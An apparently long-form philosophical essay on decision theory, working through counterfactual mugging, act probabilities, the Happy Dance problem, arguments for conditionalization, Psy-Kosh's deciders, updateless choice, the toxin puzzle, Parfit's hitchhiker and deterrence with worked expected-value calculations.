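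Holding the past fixed isn't always safe. Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed for someone who is certain that determinism is true. The bet is on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that you would keep your arm down. If it did, you win $10 by raising your arm and $1 by keeping it down. If it didn't, you lose $1 by raising your arm and $10 by keeping it down. With the past held fixed, raising your arm is better by $9 in either case. But if you raise it, the past didn't guarantee that you would keep it down, so you are sure to lose $1, whereas you would have won $1 by keeping it down. Kment proposes holding fixed the facts that your decision doesn't affect, but evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts.

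None of this helps Omega's agent justify paying. All three formulas give tails a weight of 1 once Omega has announced it, and Kment's amendment makes no difference, since tails is compatible with both paying and refusing.

### When you already know what you will do

Suppose you have refused every request for money in your life and are certain that you will refuse Omega. Your credence that you will pay is then 0, and so is your credence that you will pay *and* the coin landed tails. Jeffrey's formula requires you to divide one by the other:

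P(tails | pay) = P(tails and pay) ÷ P(pay) = 0 ÷ 0,

which is undefined. You can't even work out that paying would be a mistake. The other two formulas don't divide by the probability of the act, so they don't have this difficulty.

One solution is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, as Hájek prefers to do in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. You can then have a credence in S given A even if your credence in A is zero. This fits how we think. You may be certain that you won't drink a glass of petrol with your dinner, and just as certain that you would be ill if you did.

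Another solution is to deny that people who are still deciding have credences about what they will decide. Predicting and deciding seem to be different. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates this with neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view is based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely.

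In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separates a weak version of the claim, that someone making a choice doesn't give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong version, that they don't give their options any probabilities at all. The weak version would be enough to prevent the division by zero, but the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong one.

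Spohn's simpler argument is that probabilities for your own acts would have no use, because you choose the act you like most, however probable it is. His more technical argument is about betting. If you think an event is 60% likely, you should be willing to pay up to 60¢ for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. But bets on your own acts don't work like this. Rabinowicz gives an example in which you slightly prefer B to A, and would switch to A for a net gain of more than 4. You would accept a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, because you could then do A and gain 5. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but you would turn it down because you would gain only 2. Your willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so it doesn't reveal a probability for A.

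Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue that you shouldn't assign probabilities to the options you are choosing between. Suppose you prefer *a* to *b*, and someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if you choose *a*. You should be willing to pay any price up to $1, because you can buy the bet and then choose *a*. If your credence matches the highest price you would pay, you are therefore certain that you will choose *a*. But Levi holds that an option is open to you only if you regard it as a serious possibility that you will take it. So *b* isn't open to you, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. He grants that you could assign these probabilities without contradicting yourself, but thinks they wouldn't help you decide.

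Rabinowicz replies that if you have any doubt about whether you would choose *a* after buying the bet, you would be foolish to pay $1 for a chance of getting $1 back. Levi answers that buying the bet and choosing *a* is a single option in his example, which leaves no room for such a doubt. Even if so, both betting arguments assume that we can measure a credence by a betting price, and we can't do that when the bet affects the event it is about. Hájek is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. We would not infer from this that he has no credence about whether he will sleep.

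Hájek also denies that being certain you won't do something makes you unable to do it. Even if you are certain you will choose the red wine, you can still choose the white. You may also be sure that you will choose rationally before you have worked out which choice is rational. He adds that the strong version conflicts with conditionalization. You may have a credence today about what you will order next Tuesday. On Spohn and Levi's view, you should lose that credence when you open the menu and regain it once you have decided, although no evidence supports dropping it.

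The claim that these credences are useless is also doubtful. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses a case by Andy Egan in which you are aiming a gun at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Your initial credence that you have it is 0.3, so shooting is worth

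0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

But most people who shoot have the lesion. Given that you shoot, your credence that you have it is 0.75, and shooting is worth −5. Given that you don't, your credence is 0.125, and shooting would have been worth 7.5. So leaning either way gives you evidence for doing the opposite. Joyce argues that you should act only once you have taken this evidence into account. Your credence that you have the lesion then settles at 0.5, where both options are worth 0. To take the evidence into account, you need some idea of how likely you are to shoot.

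Vavova, in her reply to Hájek, takes the disputed claim to be about whether you may *take into account* predictions of your own choice. That is a better question than whether you may have such predictions at all. The tyrant case suggests that you sometimes should take them into account, at least when your choice is evidence about what it will cause. In most other cases you can ignore them. Someone who is certain that they will refuse Omega can still ask what would happen if they paid, and should consider the question seriously.

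### Keeping known facts fixed

If you may suppose that you pay while certain that you won't, why not suppose heads while certain of tails? Supposing that you pay is an act counterfactual, and supposing that Omega announced heads is an observation counterfactual. You have to consider different acts to choose between them. But you can't choose what you have already observed, so it isn't obvious why you should consider having observed something else.

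Refusing Omega is easy to justify on the principle that any fact you know before deciding must hold in every counterfactual you consider. You know that the coin landed tails, so it must land tails in all of them. This leaves two counterfactuals, one in which you pay and lose $100, and one in which you refuse and lose nothing. The $10,000 doesn't count in your decision because you could receive it only if the coin landed heads.

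As it stands, the principle rules out too much. If you already know that you will refuse, you can't consider paying under it, so you have nothing to choose between. The principle therefore needs exceptions for your own act and for the act's effects. You may know that you will arrive dry, because you know that you will carry your umbrella. But when you suppose that you leave the umbrella at home, you can't still assume that you will arrive dry.

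People disagree about how far the second exception extends. In a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, you are stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her when you get there. Once you are in town, you know that you got the lift. If you hold this fact fixed, paying only loses you money. But people who wouldn't pay don't get to town. Some people therefore think that the lift depends on your decision in the relevant sense, even though the lift came earlier, and that you shouldn't hold it fixed.

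Even on that generous view, Nesov's coin stays fixed. A payer and a refuser are equally likely to see tails, so the result of the toss doesn't depend on the decision in any sense. The two exceptions save the principle from absurdity without reopening the heads branch. Someone who pays has to reject the principle itself, and say that in judging a policy you may consider situations you know you aren't in. (The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands, is a harder test for the principle.)

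### The time traveller's coins

In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, Schwarz describes a case where it is less clear what it means to keep the facts fixed. A time traveller invites you to toss a fair coin. You win $2 if it lands heads and lose $1 if tails. He also tells you that all fair coins tossed today will land tails, which he knows because he saw the results before travelling back. Should you play?

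If you toss the coin, you can be confident that you will lose $1, and you would have been better off not playing. But suppose you don't toss it. The traveller has told you only about tosses that actually happen, and yours isn't one of them. If you had tossed the coin, it seems, it might just as well have landed heads as tails, and the game would have been worth

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

So whichever you do, it looks as if the other choice would have been better.

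On Gibbard and Harper's approach, the value of tossing depends on your credence t that you will toss. Tossing is worth −$1 × t + $0.50 × (1 − t), or $0.50 − $1.50 × t, which is positive if t is below one third and negative if it is above. On this approach, Schwarz says, you should do whatever you think you won't do. On Jeffrey's formula, tossing is worth −$1 however likely you are to toss, because given that you toss, the coin will land tails. Schwarz notes that a causal formula from Lewis gives the same answer.

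The principle about known facts also counts against playing. You know that every coin tossed today lands tails, so this must stay true when you suppose that you toss one. Not playing seems right to me for anyone who trusts the traveller, although Schwarz leaves the question open.

If you agree, he says, you should conclude that counterfactuals are sometimes the wrong way to think about your options. If you think instead that neither choice is rational, you have an argument against Jeffrey and Lewis. One reader doubted that the case is possible, arguing that what would have happened depends on what actually happens, so nobody could tell you about one without telling you about the other.

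Whatever the right answer is, the case gives little support to someone who wants to pay Omega. The traveller's information seems to stop applying because your coin is tossed only if you choose to toss it, whereas Omega's coin has already landed and would have landed the same way whatever you did next.

In *Supposing the truth*, Schwarz asks what happens to a known result when you suppose something you already know to be true. If nobody has tossed a particular fair coin, your credence in heads should be one half on the supposition that somebody had. But if somebody did toss it and you saw it land heads, Schwarz says you should be certain that it landed heads on the supposition that somebody tossed it. To suppose something is to revise your credences just enough to make it certain, and if you are already certain of it, there is nothing to revise.

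This conflicts with a popular analysis, on which your credence under a supposition should match the chance the outcome had just before the supposed event. The answer would then still be one half, even though you saw the coin land. *Letters from Long Ago*, by Rabinowicz, discusses "centred" chances, which depend on more than what happened before the agent's choice. Such chances might reflect a known result.

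If Schwarz is right, supposition won't give you the one half in the calculation that favors paying. Your credence in tails stays at 1 when you suppose that Omega tossed its coin, and your credence in heads becomes 1 when you suppose that the coin landed heads. To get one half, you have to set aside what Omega told you and return to your prior. The rival analysis wouldn't help much either if the chance of tails was already 1 before the toss, as it was on the common view.

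### The Happy Dance problem

Even if you return to your prior, you still have to work out what difference a policy makes, which is harder than it looks. Demski shows why in *The Happy Dance Problem*, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant's ideas. You may receive a pile of money, and if you do, you can perform a happy dance, which you would find embarrassing. No money is worth $0, money without a dance is worth $1,000, and money with a dance is worth $900. Your prior gives a probability of 0.5 to no money, 0.4 to money and a dance, and 0.1 to money and no dance. Nobody is rewarding you for dancing, so you obviously shouldn't.

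To compare the two policies, you might try conditioning on each. The policy of dancing seems to amount to "either I get no money, or I dance", which rules out only the case in which you get the money and don't dance. The remaining cases are no money, with probability 0.5, and money with a dance, with probability 0.4. The probability of money with a dance therefore becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.444, and the policy is worth 0.444 × $900 = $400. The policy of not dancing rules out only the case in which you get the money and dance. The probability of money without a dance becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.167, and the policy is worth about $167. By this calculation you should dance, apparently because refusing would make you less likely to get the money.

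This method treats the cases without money incorrectly. It counts all of them as cases where you follow the policy of dancing when you evaluate dancing, and as cases where you follow the opposite policy when you evaluate not dancing. The method therefore excludes only cases with money when it evaluates either policy, and it excludes fewer of them for the policy you expected to follow.

A natural repair is to keep the probability of money at 0.5 and change only the probability that you dance if you get it. Dancing is then worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so not dancing correctly comes out ahead. But Demski points out that the repair fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, which Omega fills according to what you would do on seeing it full. The same problem would arise in the dance if Omega tended to give the money to people who would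 dance on receiving it. Your policy would then affect whether you get the money, and the repaired method does not account for this.

The probabilities of acts and outcomes aren't enough to distinguish the two situations. You also need to divide the cases in which you received no money according to what you would have done if you had received it. The figures below show one way to do this.

| | No one predicts your dancing | Omega rewards people who would dance |
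|---|---|---|
| Money, and you dance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money, and you don't dance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money, but you would have danced | 0.4 | 0 |
| No money, and you wouldn't have danced | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the policy of dancing | $450 | $900 |
| Value of the policy of not dancing | $500 | about $167 |

In both columns, the probability is 0.5 that you get no money, 0.4 that you get it and dance, and 0.1 that you get it and don't dance. Yet you should dance in one situation and not in the other. The columns differ only in the two rows about what you would have done if you had got the money.

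Demski proposes adding these observation counterfactuals to the description of the problem. "If I saw the money, I would dance" can then be true or false even where there is no money. Conditioning on it rules out some cases without money as well as some with it, and whether the policy and the money are correlated depends on your credences. He admits that this doesn't explain where those credences come from, which makes the new counterfactuals almost as mysterious as simply writing down the probability of everything given each policy.

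A commenter asked why an agent who chooses well, and so would never dance, would have a prior that gives dancing a probability of 0.4. Demski conceded that he hadn't thought of this problem, but answered that the faulty method still fails if the agent predicts itself correctly. Suppose the agent is certain that it will dance if it gets the money. Conditioning on not dancing then leaves only the cases without money, so not dancing is worth $0 and dancing is worth $450, and the agent dances as predicted. If it is certain that it won't dance, the same method favours not dancing, so that prediction also comes true. You could tell the agent to pick the better of the two self-fulfilling predictions, but it would then have to compare what each policy would lead to, which again takes more than a probability distribution over acts and outcomes. Demski regards the matter as unsettled and stands by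 the example mainly as a warning about how not to define updateless choice.

The same difficulty arises with Omega's coin. Suppose before the toss you think you are as likely to be a payer as a refuser. There are four equally likely cases: heads with the prize, heads without it, tails and you pay, and tails and you refuse. If you rule out only the case that conflicts with each policy, paying is worth ($10,000 + $0 − $100) ÷ 3 = $3,300 and refusing is worth $10,000 ÷ 3, or about $3,333. If you change only what you do on tails, paying is worth $50 less than refusing, as it was for the causal reasoner who went back to equal weights. Both methods favour refusing, even though they start from the prior. To get the $4,950, you also have to include the link between the prize on heads and what you would do on tails.

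## Calculating with and without the update, and when the answers differ

In counterfactual mugging, you should pay if you calculate with the prior and refuse if you calculate with your updated credences. In the decisions people face, the two calculations rarely favour different acts, so it usually doesn't matter whether you give your situation a weight of 1 or the small weight it had before you got there. Some short algebra shows why, and which feature of Omega's offer makes the answers differ.

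### Why the probability usually cancels

Suppose you hold one of a million raffle tickets. The winner can choose a car, which you value at $20,000, or $15,000 in cash. You win. With your updated credences the car is better by $5,000. Judged from before the draw, the policy of taking the car is worth

0.000001 × $20,000 = $0.02,

and the policy of taking the cash is worth 1.5 cents. The car is still better, though only by half a cent. Your small chance of winning has divided both figures by a million, which can't change their order.

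To put this generally, let a situation s be everything you know at the moment of choosing, and suppose that exactly one situation will arise. Write P(s) for its prior probability, and v(s, a) for the expected utility of doing a in s, given what you know there. If what you do in one situation doesn't affect the payoffs in any other, then

ex ante value of a policy = Σ P(s) × v(s, the act it prescribes in s).

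Take two policies that differ only in one situation s, where one prescribes a and the other b. All the other terms are the same in both sums, so they drop out when you subtract:

difference = P(s) × [v(s, a) − v(s, b)].

The bracket is the comparison you make after updating. As long as P(s) is above zero, the difference is positive exactly when the bracket is positive. So the policy with the highest ex ante value prescribes, in each situation, the act with the highest ex post value.

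The lost keys example shows both parts of the cancellation. You have searched the coat without finding the keys and can now look in either the kitchen or the car. The kitchen is the better bet whether you use the updated credences of 0.6 and 0.4 or the original 0.3 and 0.2. You could even keep the coat's original 0.5, because if the keys had been in the coat, you would have found them, and it would make no difference where you would have looked next.

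For choices like these, the best option is the same whether or not the probability of a situation becomes one when you are in it. Only the stakes change. Before the draw, the choice between car and cash was worth half a cent, too little to think about, and afterwards it is worth $5,000. People therefore lose nothing by putting off planning for unlikely events until they happen.

### Conditionalization as the best plan

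The same algebra supports an argument for updating. Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, considered an agent who will learn which of several propositions is true and then choose the act with the highest expected utility by its new credences. By its present credences, the agent expects to do at least as well by conditionalizing as by any other updating rule, and for some choices it expects to do better.

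Take the umbrella again, with a credence of 0.3 in rain, a cost of 1 for carrying it and a cost of 10 for getting soaked. Add a forecast that is right nine times in ten, whatever the weather. Someone who ignores the forecast carries the umbrella every day, at a cost of 1. Someone who conditionalizes carries it when the forecast is for rain, which has a probability of 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. When the forecast is for a dry day, their credence in rain drops to 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 4.5%, and they leave the umbrella at home. Their policy is worth

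0.34 × −1 + 0.03 × −10 = −0.64,

which beats −1.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the proof. Let c(w) be the prior credence in a possible world w. After learning E, the conditionalizing agent picks an act that is at least as good as any other by the credences c(w | E), which equal c(w) ÷ c(E) in worlds where E is true. Multiplying through by c(E) turns this into a comparison in terms of the prior. Adding up these comparisons for every E the agent might learn shows that, by the prior, its whole policy is at least as good as any rival.

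Brown's theorem doesn't cover counterfactual mugging. Its proof writes utility as U(a, w), which depends only on the act and the world in which the agent performs it. A payoff like Omega's $10,000 also depends on what the agent would have done after learning something else.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved a similar result about accuracy instead of money. One way to measure inaccuracy is by the squared gap between your credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If your credence in rain is 0.7, you expect a penalty of

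0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

You would expect any other credence to do worse. Being certain of rain, for instance, has an expected penalty of 0.3. On measures with this property, conditionalizing has higher expected accuracy than any other rule.

In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina points out that arguments of this kind show that conditionalizing is the best plan, and then assume that a rational agent will carry the plan out. He says the same of a betting argument from David Lewis. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) summarises Lewis as arguing that someone who updates in any way other than conditionalizing might face two decisions, one before the evidence and one after, in which their credences lead them to options that are sure to be worse than some alternatives.

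Someone who refuses to pay Omega but defends updating on the ground that rational agents carry out the best plan may seem committed to carrying out the plan to pay. It would help them if nobody could be expected to follow that plan. The plan "Believe whatever is true", for example, would beat conditionalizing, but, as Zendejas Medina notes, no one is required to be omniscient. However, you can be expected to follow "Pay if Omega announces tails", because you know when Omega has announced tails.

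A better reply for the refuser is that the $10,000 doesn't count in favour of paying in these arguments. Zendejas Medina takes a plan's value in a world to be the value, in that world, of the act it recommends there. If the coin lands heads, the plan to pay recommends nothing, so the prize adds nothing to the plan's value. The refuser can accept the arguments for conditionalizing and still ask why the prize should count towards the plan's value. The payer can accept those arguments too, since they concern only what to believe.

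Conditionalizing can fail to be the best plan even for beliefs. In another of Horowitz's examples about pets, she is choosing between a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She wants you to be right, and she is uncannily good at matching her choice to your beliefs. You learn that the pet is a salamander. If your credence in red is 0.5, she tosses a coin, and your squared error is 0.25 however it lands. If you become certain that the pet is red, she buys the red one and your error is 0. Horowitz still thinks 0.5 is the rational response, and she concludes that conditionalizing is a good disposition to have but a bad plan. Her example differs from paying Omega because your belief changes the fact it is about, whereas paying Omega changes a payoff in a branch you know you aren't in.

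### When an act here changes a payoff there

Say that you are in one situation, "here", and might have been in another, "there". A certain policy costs you c here, but because of it you gain g there. P(here) now multiplies only the cost and P(there) only the gain, so neither of them cancels. Judged from before, the policy is worth following if

P(there) × g > P(here) × c.

In Nesov's problem the cost is $100 and the gain is $10,000. If h is the prior probability of heads, the plan to pay is worth having when

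h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100,

which means that h must be above 100 ÷ 10,100, or just under 1%. The coin doesn't have to be fair, or anywhere near it. With a coin that lands heads only 2% of the time, paying is worth 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102.

The break-even point was also 1 in 101 in the case where Omega might only be pretending that the coin landed tails. In that case it was the credence in heads you still needed to have after hearing "tails", whereas here it is a prior probability, and you can be completely certain of tails.

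Omega doesn't have to be very reliable either. Suppose it is right about payers and refusers alike with probability r. On heads, a payer can expect r × $10,000 and a refuser (1 − r) × $10,000, so being a payer gains you (2r − 1) × $10,000. With a fair coin, the plan to pay is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the $100 you would pay on tails, which requires r to be above 50.5%. If Omega is right 51% of the time, the plan has an expected value of $50 more than refusing.

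The rule also has a surprising consequence for unlikely situations. Imagine that Omega draws a ball from an urn with 999 white balls and one black ball. If the ball is white, Omega gives you $10, provided that you would have handed over $5,000 on black. It draws the black ball. Should you hand over $5,000 because of a policy that would have earned you $10? Judged from before the draw, the policy is worth

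0.999 × $10 − 0.001 × $5,000 = $9.99 − $5 = $4.99,

so the plan is to pay.

In the raffle, the low probability of winning had no effect on what you should do once you had won. Here, planning to pay is worthwhile because the black ball is unlikely. The plan has an expected cost of $5, which is a thousandth of $5,000, and an expected gain of $9.99, which is nearly all of the $10. It would be worthwhile at any price up to $9,990. If only one ball in a million were black, the limit would be nearly $10 million, even though the gain would still be only $10. Deterrence can have this structure, when being prepared to do something ruinous on the rare day that a rival attacks makes someone a little safer on most days.

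Because the plan depends on a small probability, a small error in that probability can reverse it. If one ball in 400 is black, the expected cost is $12.50 and the expected gain about $9.98, so refusing is the better plan. Someone who meets a stranger with an urn and has never thought about such deals may have no idea what the probability is, and must first decide which prior to use.

An act can also affect several other situations at once. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who is as honest as Omega but asks for nothing. No-mega predicts what you would have done if you had met Omega instead, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Being a payer is worth $4,950 if Omega comes out, while being a refuser is worth $10,000 if No-mega does. So you should plan to pay if

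(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000,

that is, if p is below about 0.33. (A commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or 0.31, by treating the payment as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) Another commenter objected that once Omega appears, you can forget about No-mega. That would be an update. If you set aside the fact that the coin landed tails, you can't then use the fact that Omega was the one who came out of the box.

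### The hidden card

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant call their card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and the threshold rule shows why. Hiding a low card costs Alice 25¢, but being a player who hides low cards saves her 75¢ when her card is high. Each card has a probability of one half, so hiding low cards is worth

0.5 × 75¢ − 0.5 × 25¢ = 25¢,

which is the difference between losing 50¢ on average and losing 25¢.

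What Alice would do with a low card affects her payoff with a high one only because Bob draws an inference when she shows him nothing. Nobody in this game offers her a deal. Bob has a reason to state his real opinion, because he loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. This is the same squared penalty used above to measure inaccuracy.

Suppose Alice instead plays against someone who says "one half" whenever he sees no card, whatever her strategy. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, she loses nothing half the time and 25¢ the other half, for an average of 12.5¢. If she always hides her card, she loses 25¢ every time. Showing a low card is therefore better by both calculations. Her card and the immediate cost of hiding it are the same as in the game against Bob, but her best plan depends on whether her opponent considers what a hidden card means.

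Keeping the secret is the better plan however rare high cards are. Suppose a fraction q of the cards are high. If Alice never shows her card, Bob says q and she loses q² dollars every time. If she shows low cards, she loses a dollar whenever she has a high one, which averages q dollars a game. She loses less by hiding, since q² is less than q for any fraction between 0 and 1. With one high card in ten, she loses 1¢ a game by hiding and an average of 10¢ by showing low cards. As high cards get rarer, Bob thinks a hidden card is less likely to be high, so hiding a low one costs her less.

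### Psy-Kosh's deciders

The two calculations can also differ when several people choose together. Psy-Kosh, a commenter on LessWrong, posed such a problem in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* to show that a puzzle about copied minds doesn't need the copies. Twenty people agree on a strategy, and then each draws and keeps one marble from the same bucket. A coin flip decides whether the bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or 2 green and 18 red. Everyone with a green marble then votes on a deal. Each of them should be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green.

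A later version has ten people and simpler numbers. An organiser tosses a fair coin and randomly picks one person to be a decider if it lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. She tells each person whether they are a decider, but not how many deciders there are. Each decider says yes or no. If all the deciders say no, she gives a charity $700. If they all say yes, she gives it $1,000 on tails but $100 on heads. If they disagree, she gives nothing. All ten people want the charity to get as much as possible.

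Before the toss, a policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group should agree to say no and collect $700. Then the organiser tells you that you are a decider. You had a 90% chance of hearing this on tails and only a 10% chance on heads, so your credence in tails should rise to 0.9. Saying yes now seems to be worth

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910,

which is more than $700. You have learned something true and updated on it correctly, and you now seem to have a good reason to abandon the agreement.

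The $910 figure is right only if the other deciders say yes whenever you do. If they do so because they all reason as you do, then your reasoning also determines what the group does in the situation where you aren't a decider and someone else reasons the same way.

| What you know | Credence in tails | Deciders say yes | Deciders say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a decider | 0.9 | $910 | $700 |
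| You aren't a decider | 0.1 | $190 | $700 |
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | $550 | $700 |

If the deciders say yes, the charity gains $210 in the first of these situations and loses $510 in the second. Each had a prior probability of one half, so the plan of saying yes is worse by

0.5 × $510 − 0.5 × $210 = $150,

the difference between $700 and $550. An onlooker who doesn't know who the deciders are will see it this way throughout. Their credence in tails is still one half, so they will hope that the deciders say no, even though they know that every decider is 90% sure of tails.

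If you take the other deciders' answers as fixed and expect them to say no, as agreed, you won't be tempted to break the agreement. Saying yes would get the charity nothing on tails and $100 on heads, for an average of $10, while saying no would get it $700. So someone who updates and counts only the effects of their own answer will keep the agreement. But they would also keep a bad agreement to say yes, because if they expected the others to say yes, saying yes would be worth $910 and saying no only 0.1 × $700 = $70.

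Changing the rules slightly makes the two calculations agree. Suppose the organiser picks one decider at random and follows only that person's answer. On tails, there is then only a 1 in 9 chance that your answer counts. If you leave out the money that doesn't depend on you, saying yes is worth

0.9 × 1/9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $110,

and saying no is worth 0.9 × 1/9 × $700 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. You should say no, just as you would have planned to. The original calculation went wrong because it gave each of the nine deciders on tails full credit for a donation that the charity receives only once.

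Psy-Kosh thought a decider's updated credence in tails is correct, but that the payout rules can require the same choice a decider would make without updating. Someone who pays Omega can likewise accept the updated credence in tails.

### Telling which kind of choice you face

You can first ask whether anything would have gone differently in the other situations you might have been in if you were the sort of person who would do the opposite of what you are now inclined to do. If not, you can choose by your present credences and ignore how likely you were to end up here. If so, you can weight the loss in this situation and the gain in the others by their prior probabilities to see whether the best plan differs from the best act.

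Later consequences in the branch you are already in don't count as being "there". If you repay your neighbour Bob so that he will buy tickets for you in future, your updated calculation includes that benefit. You also need a definite way for your choice here to make a difference elsewhere, such as a predictor, an opponent who draws inferences, or other people who reason as you do. The raffle has no such link, because nobody decided whether you would win based on which prize you would take.

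Everyday cases can be harder to spot. A friend asks whether you are planning a surprise party for her. You aren't, and you could tell her so. But if you always say no when that is true, she will know there is a party in any year you decline to answer.

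## Choosing between the best act and the best plan

The best plan includes paying Omega, but once you know that the coin landed tails, the best act is to refuse. Both claims are arithmetic, so the two sides can agree on them. They disagree about whether the best plan gives you any reason to pay when you are in the branch where paying only costs you money. Philosophers were arguing about this long before Nesov's post, mostly over promises and threats, and some of their answers don't apply to Omega.

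### Four kinds of chooser

Suppose Omega announces its deal a day before the toss. For $50, a lawyer will draw up the contract Nesov mentioned, under which you forfeit $1,000 if you refuse.

Some people always do what is best by their updated credences and never think about how they will choose later. They mean to pay, so they think the deal is worth $4,950 as it stands and see no need for a lawyer. But if the coin lands tails, they will change their minds. Omega foresees this and would give them nothing on heads, so the deal is worth $0 to them. This is true of both causal and evidential reasoners.

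A sophisticated chooser also updates, but predicts their own later choices and plans around them. They can see that they would refuse on tails without the contract and pay with it. The contract makes the deal worth

$4,950 − $50 = $4,900,

so they hire the lawyer.

A resolute chooser carries out a plan because they adopted it, even if another act now looks better. They don't need a contract to bind them, so they get the full $4,950. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in favour of resolute choice that it spares people the expense of binding themselves in advance.

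In Nesov's actual problem, you get no advance notice of the deal. The sophisticated chooser has no chance to hire anyone beforehand, so they refuse to pay. It is less clear what a resolute chooser should do, because they keep to the plans they have made, and they never made one about Omega. To pay, they would have to keep to a plan they *would* have made if they had known about the deal, which is a much stronger requirement.

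Updateless decision theory does require this, whether or not anyone ever adopted the best policy. Wei Dai, who credits Nesov with the idea of not updating in this problem, set out the general theory in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an agent who chooses policies can always imitate one who updates, because "update, then do what looks best" is itself a policy, but the reverse isn't always possible. Choosing policies therefore never does worse when agents are scored by ex ante value, though someone who refuses Omega doesn't accept that way of scoring.

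An updateless chooser isn't simply readier to part with money. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case in which updating makes some people pay when they shouldn't. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, who is honest and knows the truth, may send you a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. An evidential reasoner who gets the letter pays, because paying would be conclusive evidence that the house is fine. But paying doesn't remove any termites. If their prior probability is 10%, people who would pay lose an average of

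0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900,

and people who would refuse lose $100,000. The updateless chooser refuses, and so does the causal reasoner.

### The toxin, the hitchhiker and the deterrent

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, a billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking. Intending to drink and then drinking is a much better plan than doing neither. By the afternoon, however, you will already have the million or not, so drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that you can't form an intention merely because having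 it would pay, and that you need a reason to do what you intend.

Parfit's hitchhiker faces a similar difficulty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival and detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Someone who would pay has an expected loss of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

while someone who wouldn't has an expected loss of $990,000. Yet once you are in town, paying the driver gains you nothing.

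Nuclear deterrence works in the same way until it fails. Suppose a country's threat to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%. An attack would do the country 1,000 units of harm, and retaliating would add another 500 through fallout and further exchanges. The plan to retaliate has an expected harm of 0.01 × 1,500 = 15 units, compared with 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units for the plan not to retaliate. But if the unlikely attack comes, retaliating adds 500 units of harm and prevents nothing.

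In all of these cases, the best plan calls for an act that does no good when the time comes. The cases differ in who benefits.

| Situation | What the plan now costs you | Where the benefit is |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin, with the money in the bank | A day's illness | Your own branch: you have the million |
| Hitchhiker, safe in town | $1,000 | Your own branch: you are alive |
| Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, seen to be full | $1,000 | Your own branch: the million is in front of you |
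| Deterrence, after an attack | 500 units of harm | Only branches in which no attack came |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $100 | Only the heads branch |

David Gauthier came to think that this difference matters. He had once defended carrying out even a threat that had failed, but by 1994 he held that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test, since losing $1,000 is better than dying, and so does the person who drinks the toxin with a million in the bank. The country under attack fails it, because it would have been better off without a policy of retaliating. Omega's agent also fails, because someone who was never disposed to pay would be in the same tails branch with $100 more. Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier as a forerunner of updateless choice, but under his later test you should refuse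 to pay Omega.

The hitchhiker case is weaker support for paying Omega than it first appears, because the driver has given you a benefit and Omega has given you nothing. Our reactions to the hitchhiker may not be very reliable either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 beside a full transparent box, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that the image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying a rescuer, may explain the difference.

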